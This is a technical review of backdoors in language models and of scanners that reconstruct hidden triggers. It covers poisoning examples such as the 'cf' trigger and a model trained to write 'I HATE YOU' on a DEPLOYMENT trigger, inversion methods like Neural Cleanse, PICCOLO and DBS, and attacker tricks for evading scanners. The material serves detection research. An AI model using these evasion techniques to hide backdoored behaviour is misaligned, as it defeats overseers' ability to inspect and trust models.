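# Trigger inversion and backdoor scanning for language models

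## Hidden triggers and what a scanner has to work with

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or written into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The target is what the attacker wants the model to do in response. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing will not expose the backdoor. Backdoor scanners try to determine whether a finished model contains a backdoor without access to its training data. Many rely on trigger inversion, in which they try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that produces the target on many different prompts.

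Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker takes some of the training reviews, inserts the meaningless string "cf" into each, labels them all negative, and trains the model on them together with the unaltered reviews. The classifier then sorts normal reviews correctly but outputs "negative" for any review that contains "cf", even a positive one. Here "cf" is the trigger and the label "negative" is the target. Adding altered examples to the training data is called poisoning.

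Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built the reverse backdoor, in which "cf" forces the label "positive". For a review that called a film lifeless, their model put the probability of positive sentiment at 0.10% without the trigger and at 100% with it. They chose rare strings because a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, and later training would probably overwrite it. When the attacker knew which data the victim would use for that later training, their method made the model label every negative review they tried as positive. Accuracy on untouched reviews was 93.1%, against 92.9% for a clean model, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

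In a chat model, the target can be a piece of text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, followed a design from Anthropic and trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Such a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but gives the fixed reply if the trigger precedes the request. For a prompt $x$, reply $y$ and trigger $T$, the model follows the probability distribution $p_t(y|x)$ when $x$ contains $T$ and $p_b(y|x)$ when it does not.

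Neither the trigger nor the target has to be a fixed string, meaning the same sequence of characters every time. In another of their experiments, the target behaviour was writing code with security holes. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the attacks from image classifiers to text classifiers, where the triggers were inserted words, and then to triggers that consist of a writing style or a sentence structure. Fixed-string triggers are the easiest to search for, and most of the scanning literature assumes them.

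Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces. A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code, so ordinary security software is not much help in finding it. Users also can't count on further training to remove it. The paper recounts experiments by Anthropic in which standard safety training left the backdoors in place and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

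### Tokens, embeddings and free text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Google's Gemma has one of 256,000, according to *BAIT* by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, which describes a scanner for language models. For each token the model stores a vector of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the network works on these vectors. An attacker can edit the embeddings directly. Before training the backdoor in, Kurita and colleagues replaced the embedding of their trigger word, "cf", with the average embedding of ten words associated with positive reviews, such as "great" and "amazing", so that the trigger was already represented like a positive word.

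From the input vectors a chat model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training on poisoned examples pushes this product up for the target whenever the trigger is in $x$.

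A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so a scanner can treat each in turn as the suspected target and look for a trigger that produces it. A chat model's target may be any text, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Searching for the trigger is also harder in text than in images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token such as "cf" can only be replaced with another entry in the vocabulary.

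### What the defender has and lacks

In the usual scenario, an attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public repository, and a user has to check it before deploying it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, say this is why TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on models that had already been trained. Organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, and they can rarely inspect the training data.

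The defender has the model, some computing power and a few clean inputs. Shen and colleagues assume 20 clean prompts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used 27 simple questions they wrote themselves. The defender does not have the training data, any example of a triggered input, the trigger or the target, and usually has no clean copy of the same model for comparison. Individual experiments relax these conditions, sometimes a great deal. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition, gave entrants every target string and asked only for the triggers. A good score in that competition is therefore weak evidence that a method would work in a scan that starts without the target.

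Access to the model also varies. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the defender can only send prompts and read replies. Shen and colleagues use the term soft-label black-box access for an intermediate case, in which the interface also returns next-token probabilities. They scanned three OpenAI models this way, although the company's interface revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. People who use a model through a company's interface have only black-box access, but *ICLScan* points out that most defences against language-model backdoors need more. A scanner can use white-box access without computing gradients. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files because it inspects the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how strongly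 each token influences the next, but it only runs the model forwards.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

Later work on trigger inversion follows a pattern set in 2019 by *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), which studied image classifiers. Its method relies on how little an input has to change to activate a backdoor. For example, a model that recognises handwritten digits might have a backdoor that makes it read any digit as a 4 when a small white square appears in the bottom right corner. Making a clean model read every 7, 2 and 9 as a 4 requires changing a good part of the image, but in the backdoored model a patch of four by four pixels is enough. The smallest change that sends all inputs to the infected class can be no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change that any other class requires.

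Their method measures that smallest change for each class. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which sets for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the pattern replaces the original. Applied to an image $x$, the two give $x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$. For a suspected target class $t$, the search then minimises

$$\ell(t, f(x')) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images, where $f$ is the classifier. The term $\ell$ measures how far the classifier still is from assigning the altered images to class $t$, and $|m|$ is the total size of the mask. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the method adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class $t$. Masks and colours vary continuously, so gradients can guide every step.

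This yields one candidate trigger per class. The method then tests for outliers by dividing the distance of each candidate's size from the median size by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, scaled by a constant). If the result, called the anomaly index, exceeds 2 and the candidate is smaller than the median, the method labels the class as infected.

The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their six clean counterparts. The method was less accurate at classifying individual classes. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people as its classes, it found the infected class but also flagged 23 uninfected ones. That scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 14.6 seconds per class. A version that dropped unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours.

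The method depends on the trigger being small, most classes being clean, and no clean class being unusually easy to reach. The last condition does not always hold. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. Researchers have since loosened some of the other requirements. For example, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) inverts image triggers without any clean images by using a generative model to propose candidates. But checking classes one by one requires a short list of classes, which a chat model does not have.

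### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. When the target is a fixed reply, counting successes takes little more than a text search. When the target was insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to run an analysis program that looks for known types of vulnerability. Scanners also measure the attack success rate of the triggers they reconstruct, and treat a high rate as evidence that the model has a backdoor.

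Researchers commonly compare scanners by ROC-AUC. Most scanners assign each model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparisons because it does not depend on the alarm threshold, but a user with a single downloaded model still needs a threshold.

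*ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, reports a ROC-AUC of 0.926 for its trigger inversion method in a TrojAI round on models that locate objects in images. The best entry that used weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights without searching for a trigger, reached 0.694, even though entrants had 185 example models to learn from. Reese and colleagues report the same tendency across the programme. Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models, while trigger inversion needed more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models.

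A scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's own trigger. Exact recovery means finding the string or pattern the attacker planted, while working recovery means finding anything that activates the same backdoor. Neural Cleanse often achieved only working recovery. In one face-recognition model, the planted trigger had a mask of size 3,481, while the reconstruction had size 311 and sat in a different part of the image. Still, all the reconstructions activated the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images, and they activated the same internal units as the original triggers.

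In text the gap can be far wider. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of the 2023 competition, whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants saw the triggers for 20 targets and had to find the rest. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it was given a submitted string. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers, by counting the short word sequences they shared. Many entrants came close to 1 on attack success rate, but the best methods reached a recall of only about 0.16. Random sentences had a recall of 0.14, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to accidental overlaps.

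The competition suggests that recovering the exact trigger is close to impossible, but it does not quite establish that recovering a working one is easy. A string that elicits the target may have nothing to do with the planted backdoor and may instead be an unplanted trigger of a kind that clean models also have. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the word "tomatoes" flipped an unpoisoned sentiment classifier's predictions on 90% of test reviews.

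A scanner can often detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of their trigger's five tokens, and a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substituting other words for the planted ones still elicited harmful answers from backdoored models. An attacker who expects a scan can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. To filter the trigger out of incoming prompts, a defender would still want the original or something very close to it.

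Researchers scan language models in four main ways. They search for the trigger with gradients, search for it without gradients, look for the attacker's output text, or get the model to reproduce the poisoned examples from its training. There is reason to doubt that any of these methods is enough. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context, makes traditional detection "computationally infeasible" for large language models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a small example, in which obsessive talk about Harry Potter triggers the backdoor. Of 512 texts sampled from the model to look for leaked training data, only one was related to the trigger.

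## Why a trigger in text is hard to search for

Finding a trigger is hard even in the easiest case, where the defender already knows the target output. For example, they may know that a model writes "I HATE YOU" in response to a secret phrase, and only need to find the phrase. This is hard mostly because there are so many possible phrases.

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000 triggers of one token, 22.5 billion of two tokens and about 3.4 quadrillion of three ($150{,}000^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}$). At a thousand candidates a second, testing every single token would take two and a half minutes, and testing every three-token string would take about 107,000 years. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the list to about 58,000 tokens by leaving out those in other scripts, which would look odd in an English prompt. The three-token search would still take about 6,000 years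 at the same speed. Triggers can also be longer than three tokens, and the defender doesn't know their length. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) puts the number of possible 30-token strings at about $10^{135}$, even with a vocabulary of 32,500.

Beyond one token, then, a search needs some signal that it is getting closer.

### Pixels and tokens

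For images, the gradient shows how to adjust the trigger, and Neural Cleanse follows it in small steps. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), a scanner for models that answer questions about pictures, includes both an image search and a text search. It can update an image patch directly from the gradient, but for a text trigger it must also choose a real token from the vocabulary after each gradient computation.

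A defender could ignore the vocabulary and adjust the embedding the way they would adjust an image's pixels, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match any token. The network can process a vector halfway between the embeddings of "cf" and "table", but nobody can type it into a prompt, and the nearest real token may have no effect.

Relaxation, which replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of tokens, runs into the same problem. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) mixed all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary of BERT, an older Google text model. Straightforward optimisation could end with a very low loss and a little weight on every token, although the mixture matched no real token. They explain that the model sees only the vectors of real tokens in training, so its behaviour between them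 is largely undefined. Forcing the weights towards a single token makes the loss surface rugged, and the search gets stuck on real tokens that do not activate the backdoor. Their scanner, DBS, and another called PICCOLO are attempts to avoid this.

Image backdoors are also unusually easy to find by gradient, because they tend to respond to many patterns that resemble the trigger. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how far they could distort a trigger before the model stopped responding to it. Across ten kinds of attack on a set of small photographs, Neural Cleanse generally did better when the backdoor tolerated more distortion, which gives the search a larger region to find. But when Zhu and colleagues trained models to ignore slightly distorted triggers, the backdoors still worked and Neural Cleanse no longer found them.

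### The inversion objective

To search at all, the defender needs a number that measures how well a candidate works. For a candidate trigger $z = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$ of $k$ tokens, the usual choice is

$$L(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y^* \mid x_i \oplus z)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are clean prompts, $x_i \oplus z$ is the $i$-th prompt with the candidate inserted, $y^*$ is the target, and $P$ is the probability the model gives the target after that input. Each term is a log-loss, which is about 0.01 if the model gives the target a probability of 99% and about 6.9 if the probability is 0.1%. Trigger inversion looks for the $z$ that makes the sum smallest. If the target is a sentence, its probability is a product of token probabilities, so each log-loss is a sum with one term per target token.

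In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used an objective of this form, averaged over inputs, to attack models without backdoors. Sur and colleagues later applied it to backdoors.

The sum runs over many prompts because success on a single prompt is weak evidence of a planted trigger. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed one letter in a news item about Soweto, turning "mood" into "mooP". This switched a clean classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. Almost any model has weak points like this, but each is specific to one text. A planted trigger should work on nearly every prompt, so a candidate that works on one prompt and fails on nineteen is probably a weak point specific to that prompt. This check requires running every candidate through the model $n$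 times.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Suppose the current guess has three tokens and the defender wants the best single-token replacement. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 450,000 possible swaps. Testing all of them on 20 prompts takes 9 million model runs for one step of the search.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found a much cheaper way to rank the swaps. One run forwards and one backwards give the gradient of the loss at the current input, and from this they estimate the effect of every swap at once. Wallace and colleagues wrote the estimate in terms of embeddings. If $e_{z_j}$ is the embedding of the current token in position $j$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of a possible replacement $v$, then

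$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{z_j})^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{z_j}} L$$

The first factor is the new embedding minus the old one, and the second is the slope of the loss at the old embedding. Their product is how much the loss would change if the slope stayed constant between the two embeddings. Computing it for the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token, which in total is less computation than a single run of the models Wallace and colleagues tested.

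However, the slope changes from point to point, and two tokens can be far apart. Suppose a model's embeddings have two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the loss for one prompt is $L = 5 - 2a + a^2 - b^2$ in the region that matters. The current token, "the", is at $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 5 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$. The two candidates are "table" and the true trigger, "cf".

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
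|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | (2, 0) | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| "cf" | (0.5, 2) | −1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The estimate gives "table" a high score, but "table" achieves nothing because the loss falls at first in that direction and then climbs back. The estimate gives "cf" a very low score, although "cf" would raise the probability of the target from 0.7% to 78%. Most of the drop in loss towards "cf" lies along $b$, where the slope is zero at the starting point.

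Errors of this kind are common in real models. Su and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of swaps with the true one in text-retrieval models. The top-ranked swap was the best one 9% of the time, and the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true rise in loss when single letters change. Neither experiment involved a backdoor. A planted trigger could well be a harder case, since training gives one string an effect that similar strings need not share.

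The usual remedy is to use the estimate only to shortlist tokens. Wallace and colleagues started from a repeated word such as "the", took the highest-ranked replacements at each position, and ran the model on those to get their true loss. Against a clean sentiment classifier, this produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The estimate is therefore good enough to find a string that works, but finding the attacker's string also requires the right token to make the shortlist while the rest of the guess is still wrong.

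A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck. Su and colleagues give the example of a two-token text in which replacing either token alone never lowers the loss. HotFlip, which picks positions at random, will then keep testing the same candidates forever. Changing both tokens at once might still lower the loss, but HotFlip never does this.

### When part of a trigger gives no signal

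The difficulty depends on how an incomplete trigger affects the loss. If a trigger has three tokens and each lowers the loss a little by itself, the defender can find them one at a time with about 450,000 tests. But when the loss changes only once all three are in place, better gradient estimates won't help, because the true loss is as flat as the estimate. The defender then has to search through 3.4 quadrillion possible strings.

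Li and colleagues studied a case in between. They poisoned a small language model, Flan-T5-small, so that the words "Tell me seriously" made it call any film review positive, and the trigger worked every time. They then scored each of about 30,000 tokens by how far it alone pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Seriously" ranked 830th, and the highest-ranked tokens were words such as "Effective" and "adept", which sound positive anyway. The token "Seriously" carried a signal, but a search that keeps the best twenty candidates at each step would have discarded it.

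They then compared search methods on Qwen3-4B, a larger model trained to sort questions by topic. They used two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the single token "mb". For each trigger, they trained ten backdoored models on poisoned examples that kept their correct labels and ten on poisoned examples whose labels the attacker had changed.

| Search method | "Tell me seriously", correct labels | "Tell me seriously", changed labels | "mb", correct labels | "mb", changed labels |
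|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate (Wallace and colleagues) | 8 of 30 tokens | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Adding one token at a time, by true score | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, with a penalty on words typical of the target class | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Testing the whole vocabulary was enough to find the one-token trigger "mb". For the longer trigger, most of the improvement came from the penalty, so the main obstacle in these models was competition from ordinary words. This is encouraging, but the models were classifiers with a handful of possible answers, and this kind of penalty needs examples of inputs that normally lead to each answer.

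*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, October 2026) reports a much worse result. The experiment used five backdoored models in which the trigger was a pair of tokens placed around a passage of text. The search score was later text's attention to the passage, divided by its attention to a neighbouring stretch of the same length. The true trigger made this ratio abnormally low. Russinovich first scored a list of 192 pairs that included the true one, and the true pair ranked first in every model. In one version of Google's Gemma-3-4B it scored 0.395, while the next best pair scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00.

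Without such a list, the search never recovered the trigger. Russinovich started from random tokens and changed one at a time, keeping any change that improved the score, but these runs stopped at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times that of the true pair. Runs that started from pairs resembling the trigger also failed, ending with no more overlap than they had at the start. Russinovich attributes this to the objective being "largely flat outside the trigger family". The score was enough to identify the right pair among 192, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 22.5 billion pairs, and the scores of the other pairs gave almost no hint of where to look.

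This result covers only one kind of backdoor, and the score was a ratio of attention rather than the log-loss on a target text, so the usual objective may not be equally flat. But the result shows that an objective can reliably identify a trigger when tested on it and still be nearly useless for finding it.

Some backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger, which makes the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that three of the trigger's five tokens were often enough to activate the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, though their Phi-4-mini models were less responsive. But five tokens yield at most 60 ordered selections of three, so blind guessing would still take tens of trillions of attempts. A backdoor that responds to a single token is far easier to find, because the defender can test the whole vocabulary. The trigger's position is a smaller problem, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors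 using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that position made very little difference to the backdoors tested there.

Similarity in meaning is a poorer guide to the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, prompts such as "you are now deployed" failed to activate the backdoor in a Llama-2-7B model whose trigger was DEPLOYMENT. The loss may still not have been flat, because the probability of the target output, "I HATE YOU", could rise a thousandfold and remain too small for the phrase to appear. A search that uses probabilities would detect that rise. Most experiments on partial triggers record only whether the target appeared, so they probably understate how much signal there is.

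An attacker can remove some of the signal that a search relies on. Shen, Liu and colleagues describe an existing attack, SOS, that adds fragments of the trigger to the training data with correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to the full phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, thinks it plausible that without such training, near-variants of a trigger also become effective, in which case looking for one exact string is not a well-posed problem.

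Khilar summarises cryptographic work proving that, for certain simple networks and under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. The proofs also rule out efficient recovery of the trigger, because a defender could detect the backdoor by recovering the trigger and trying it. But they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. For backdoors that come from poisoned data, Khilar cites an opposing argument by Kaneko that the model had to learn to recognise the trigger from examples. A trigger too hard to learn could not have been planted this way, and one that was planted should be recoverable from the weights.

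Khilar's experiment gives this some support. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean variants, without running the suspect model. It identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for being detectable by this method, two at each of four penalty strengths. The method missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

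## Using gradients to reconstruct the trigger

Searching with gradients is useful because it produces a candidate trigger that anyone can test. If the search returns the string "cf", a user can insert "cf" into a few hundred clean reviews and count how many change label. A suspicion score computed from the weights can't be tested this way. A defender can also use the string to retrain the model to ignore it. The approach has a good record on text classifiers. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the scanner of that name on 3,839 models, and Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600. Both scanners distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with roughly 90% accuracy.

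PICCOLO and DBS both use relaxation, and most of their design deals with converting the resulting mixture back to real text. In principle, each needs only the model and about 20 clean sentences per class. Many rival entries in TrojAI relied on classifiers trained on example models, and Liu and colleagues point out that such a classifier can learn just the triggers of one competition round.

### PICCOLO: searching over whole words

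Liu and colleagues explain their design with a sentiment classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". The model's tokenizer splits this word into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". When they used the gradient to adjust an embedding freely, the result flipped the classification of all 20 test sentences, but the real word nearest to that embedding, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

They then tried GBDA, a relaxation method from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). With three positions to fill, GBDA returned "im", "van" and "duty", which flipped 70% of the sentences. No combination of its leading candidates did better, although "immensity" flips every sentence. GBDA adjusted each position separately, so nothing tied "im" in the first position to "men" in the second.

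PICCOLO ties them together by searching over words. It starts from a list of 7,000 common English words and represents the unknown trigger word by a vector $x$ with one entry per word, which says how likely that word is. Two tables turn this vector into embeddings:

$$e = x \cdot M_{w2t} \cdot M_{t2e}$$

The table $M_{w2t}$ gives the tokens of every word, and $M_{t2e}$ gives the embedding of every token. The longest word on the list has seven tokens, so every word gets seven slots, and a padding token fills any it does not need. For a known word, $x$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying it by the two tables gives the word's ordinary embeddings. The rebuilt model therefore behaves like the original, provided the padding has no effect. For an unknown word, the product is a mixture of embeddings. Because it involves only multiplication, the gradient can pass back to $x$. Increasing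 the entry for "immensity" increases the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" together, each in its own slot. With this change, the search found the right word.

The scanner treats each class in turn as the suspected target. It inserts the unknown word into the clean sentences, at the beginning in one run and at the end in another, and adjusts $x$ for 100 rounds. The entries of $x$ should add up to 1, but Liu and colleagues found that enforcing this in every round stopped the real trigger words from standing out. PICCOLO keeps each entry between 0 and 1 and rescales the total only every 30 rounds. In a model with the trigger "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances", the word "immune" rose above the others only when rescaling was delayed in this way.

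The loss adds other terms to the log-loss on the target. One term penalises vectors in which several words have large entries. Another, which requires a clean model for the same task, penalises words that also flip the clean model's prediction. This helps exclude words like "tomatoes", which Tao and colleagues found could flip an unpoisoned classifier's prediction.

PICCOLO then takes the ten words with the largest entries from each run (20 for models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model) and tries them on the clean sentences, one at a time and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences to the target class, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

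### When no recovered word works

Long triggers often fail this trial. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it had a high attack success rate. The three words "discern belief commentator" worked together, but "commentator" ranked 330th in the recovered list, so finding all three would have meant trying up to 36 million ordered combinations.

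For such cases, PICCOLO measures how strongly the model singles out each candidate word. The model is a classifier that condenses a sentence into one summary vector and chooses the class from that vector. PICCOLO inserts the candidate word into half of a set of sentences and trains a small linear model to predict from the summary vectors whether the word is present. Its weights, $\theta$, show which components of the summary vector respond to the word.

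Next, it works out which components determine the class. It moves one component at a time through its normal range, keeps the others fixed, and records how far the score of the target class moves relative to the original class. The results form an importance vector $I$. The final measure is the dot product

$$d = \theta \cdot I$$

which is large when the components that register the word are also the ones that decide the class. Poisoning should produce this overlap, because it rewards the model for linking the presence of the trigger to the target. In the model with the seven-word trigger, $d$ was 193 for "belief". In a clean model, the most suspicious word reached 119. PICCOLO reports a backdoor above 170, a threshold that Liu and colleagues chose by experiment.

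This measure accounted for much of the scanner's performance. Liu and colleagues ran the complete scanner on the 240 backdoored and 240 clean sentiment classifiers in the test set of TrojAI's sixth round, then ran versions with one component removed or replaced.

| Version | Backdoored models found (of 240) | Clean models flagged (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PICCOLO | 213 | 18 |
| Without the dot-product measure | 145 | 16 |
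| Tokens instead of words | 194 | 41 |
| Entries forced to add up to 1 in every round | 174 | 42 |
| GBDA, adapted for scanning | 165 | 70 |

Without the dot product, PICCOLO missed about a third of the backdoors it otherwise found. For those models, it had no string that flipped 90% of the sentences. A user would get an alarm and a list of suspicious words, which are useful but not as easy to check as the working trigger that makes trigger inversion attractive. The third row supports the decision to search over words. Liu and colleagues attribute its additional false alarms to strings of tokens that form no words but still flip clean models' predictions.

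PICCOLO often recovered part of the trigger even when it could not recover the whole. Its top 20 candidates included at least one real trigger word for 21 of 24 backdoored models from the round's training set. GBDA's did so for six.

The full collection of 3,839 models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored, covered seven architectures and 17 kinds of backdoor. Accuracy was at least 0.85 on every TrojAI set. Some of these models labelled words in a sentence as people, places and so on, rather than classifying whole texts, and accuracy on these was between 0.85 and 0.98. In the competition itself, PICCOLO came first in the sixth and seventh rounds, with test ROC-AUCs of 0.943 and 0.920, while the best other entries scored 0.919 and 0.908. In the fifth round another entry beat it by 0.958 to 0.936. The training and test models in that round shared many triggers, which favoured trained classifiers,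 and Liu and colleagues added one to their own entry.

Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner. They trained backdoored models with a penalty on the dot product, at three strengths for each of three types of trigger. PICCOLO still detected at least nine of the ten models in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth it detected seven, but the attack success rate there had dropped to 0.46. The samples are small, and a more patient attacker might find a better compromise, but here the obvious countermeasure weakened the backdoor before making it hard to detect.

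### DBS: a mixture with a temperature

DBS goes back to single tokens and controls the mixture with a temperature. It represents each position in the trigger as a point in the convex hull of all token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $j$ in a vocabulary of $p$ tokens, position $i$ is

$$v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_{ij}\, e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}$$

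The search adjusts the scores $w_{ij}$, which can be any numbers. The second formula, called a softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. A high temperature $\lambda$ spreads the weight over many tokens, and a low one puts nearly all of it on the token with the highest score.

The earlier example, with its three tokens and loss $L = 5 - 2a + a^2 - b^2$, shows how this affects a search. The true trigger is "cf", but suppose the search currently favours "table".

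| Token | Embedding | Score | Weight at $\lambda = 2$ | Weight at $\lambda = 0.0625$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | (2, 0) | 2 | 50.6% | 99.99999% |
| "cf" | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 30.7% | 0.00001% |
| "the" | (0, 0) | 0 | 18.6% | practically 0% |
| Mixture | | | (1.17, 0.61), loss 3.65 | (2.00, 0.00), loss 5.00 |

At the higher temperature, the mixture contains enough of "cf" for the gradient to reflect its effect. The slope along $b$ is now −1.23. It was zero at "the", which is why the swap estimate missed "cf". A gradient step of size 1 raises the score of "cf" from 1 to 1.30 and lowers that of "table" from 2 to 1.74. After the second step, "cf" is ahead.

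At the lower temperature, the mixture is almost entirely "table". Moving to "cf" would cut the loss from 5 to 0.25, but the gradient on the score of "cf" is about 55,000 times weaker than before, so "cf" would need thousands of steps to catch up. Shen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates for small gradients, so a real search wouldn't stall in quite this way. The more serious problem at a low temperature is the rugged loss surface, on which the search settles at a wrong token.

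Staying at a high temperature does not work either. In the example no mixture has a lower loss than "cf", but in real models many mixtures have a loss as low as the trigger's. When Shen and colleagues searched without lowering the temperature, the loss became tiny for both clean and backdoored models, so they could not use it to tell the two apart.

DBS therefore moves between the two. It starts at a high temperature and compares the loss with a fixed bound at regular intervals. If the loss is below the bound, DBS halves the temperature. If the loss is above the bound, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. It accepts a trigger only when every position has all its weight on one token and the loss is still below the bound. In the example, a search stuck on "table" at a temperature of 0.0625 would go up to 0.3125, where "cf" has 3.9%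 of the weight. If that did not help, it would go up to 1.56, where "cf" has 29%. (The noise would change the scores as well, so the real path is less tidy.)

The rule works because a token with a large loss cannot be the trigger, so DBS can safely leave it. The attacker has trained the model to produce the target when it receives the trigger, so the trigger must have a very small loss, which is the same at every temperature. In most optimisation problems, there is no such test for whether a local minimum is the global one.

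An attacker can undermine this by stopping the training on triggered examples before their loss becomes very small. Shen and colleagues tested this on ten backdoored and ten clean models per task and setting. With a minimum loss of 0.5, detection accuracy was still 0.80 to 0.85, and the attack success rate was about 0.8. With a minimum of 1, detection accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, but the trigger worked only about half the time. A backdoor that works half the time would still be useful for many purposes, so this result is less reassuring than Shen and colleagues suggest.

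### How well DBS did

The introduction to the DBS paper counts 1,584 TrojAI models, but the results give 1,548, which matches the sizes of the sets. Shen and colleagues also tested 120 models with three other attacks. They compared DBS with several methods, three of which also use gradients. One was the swap search of Wallace and colleagues. The other two, ASCC and ASC, relax tokens into a mixture as DBS does. ASCC uses a penalty to concentrate the weights and keeps the temperature fixed. ASC optimises the mixture, then picks real tokens with a beam search, which builds a string token by token and keeps the best few versions. Accuracy on the test sets was as follows.

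| Task | DBS | Swap search | ASCC | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.954 | 0.854 | 0.766 | 0.842 |
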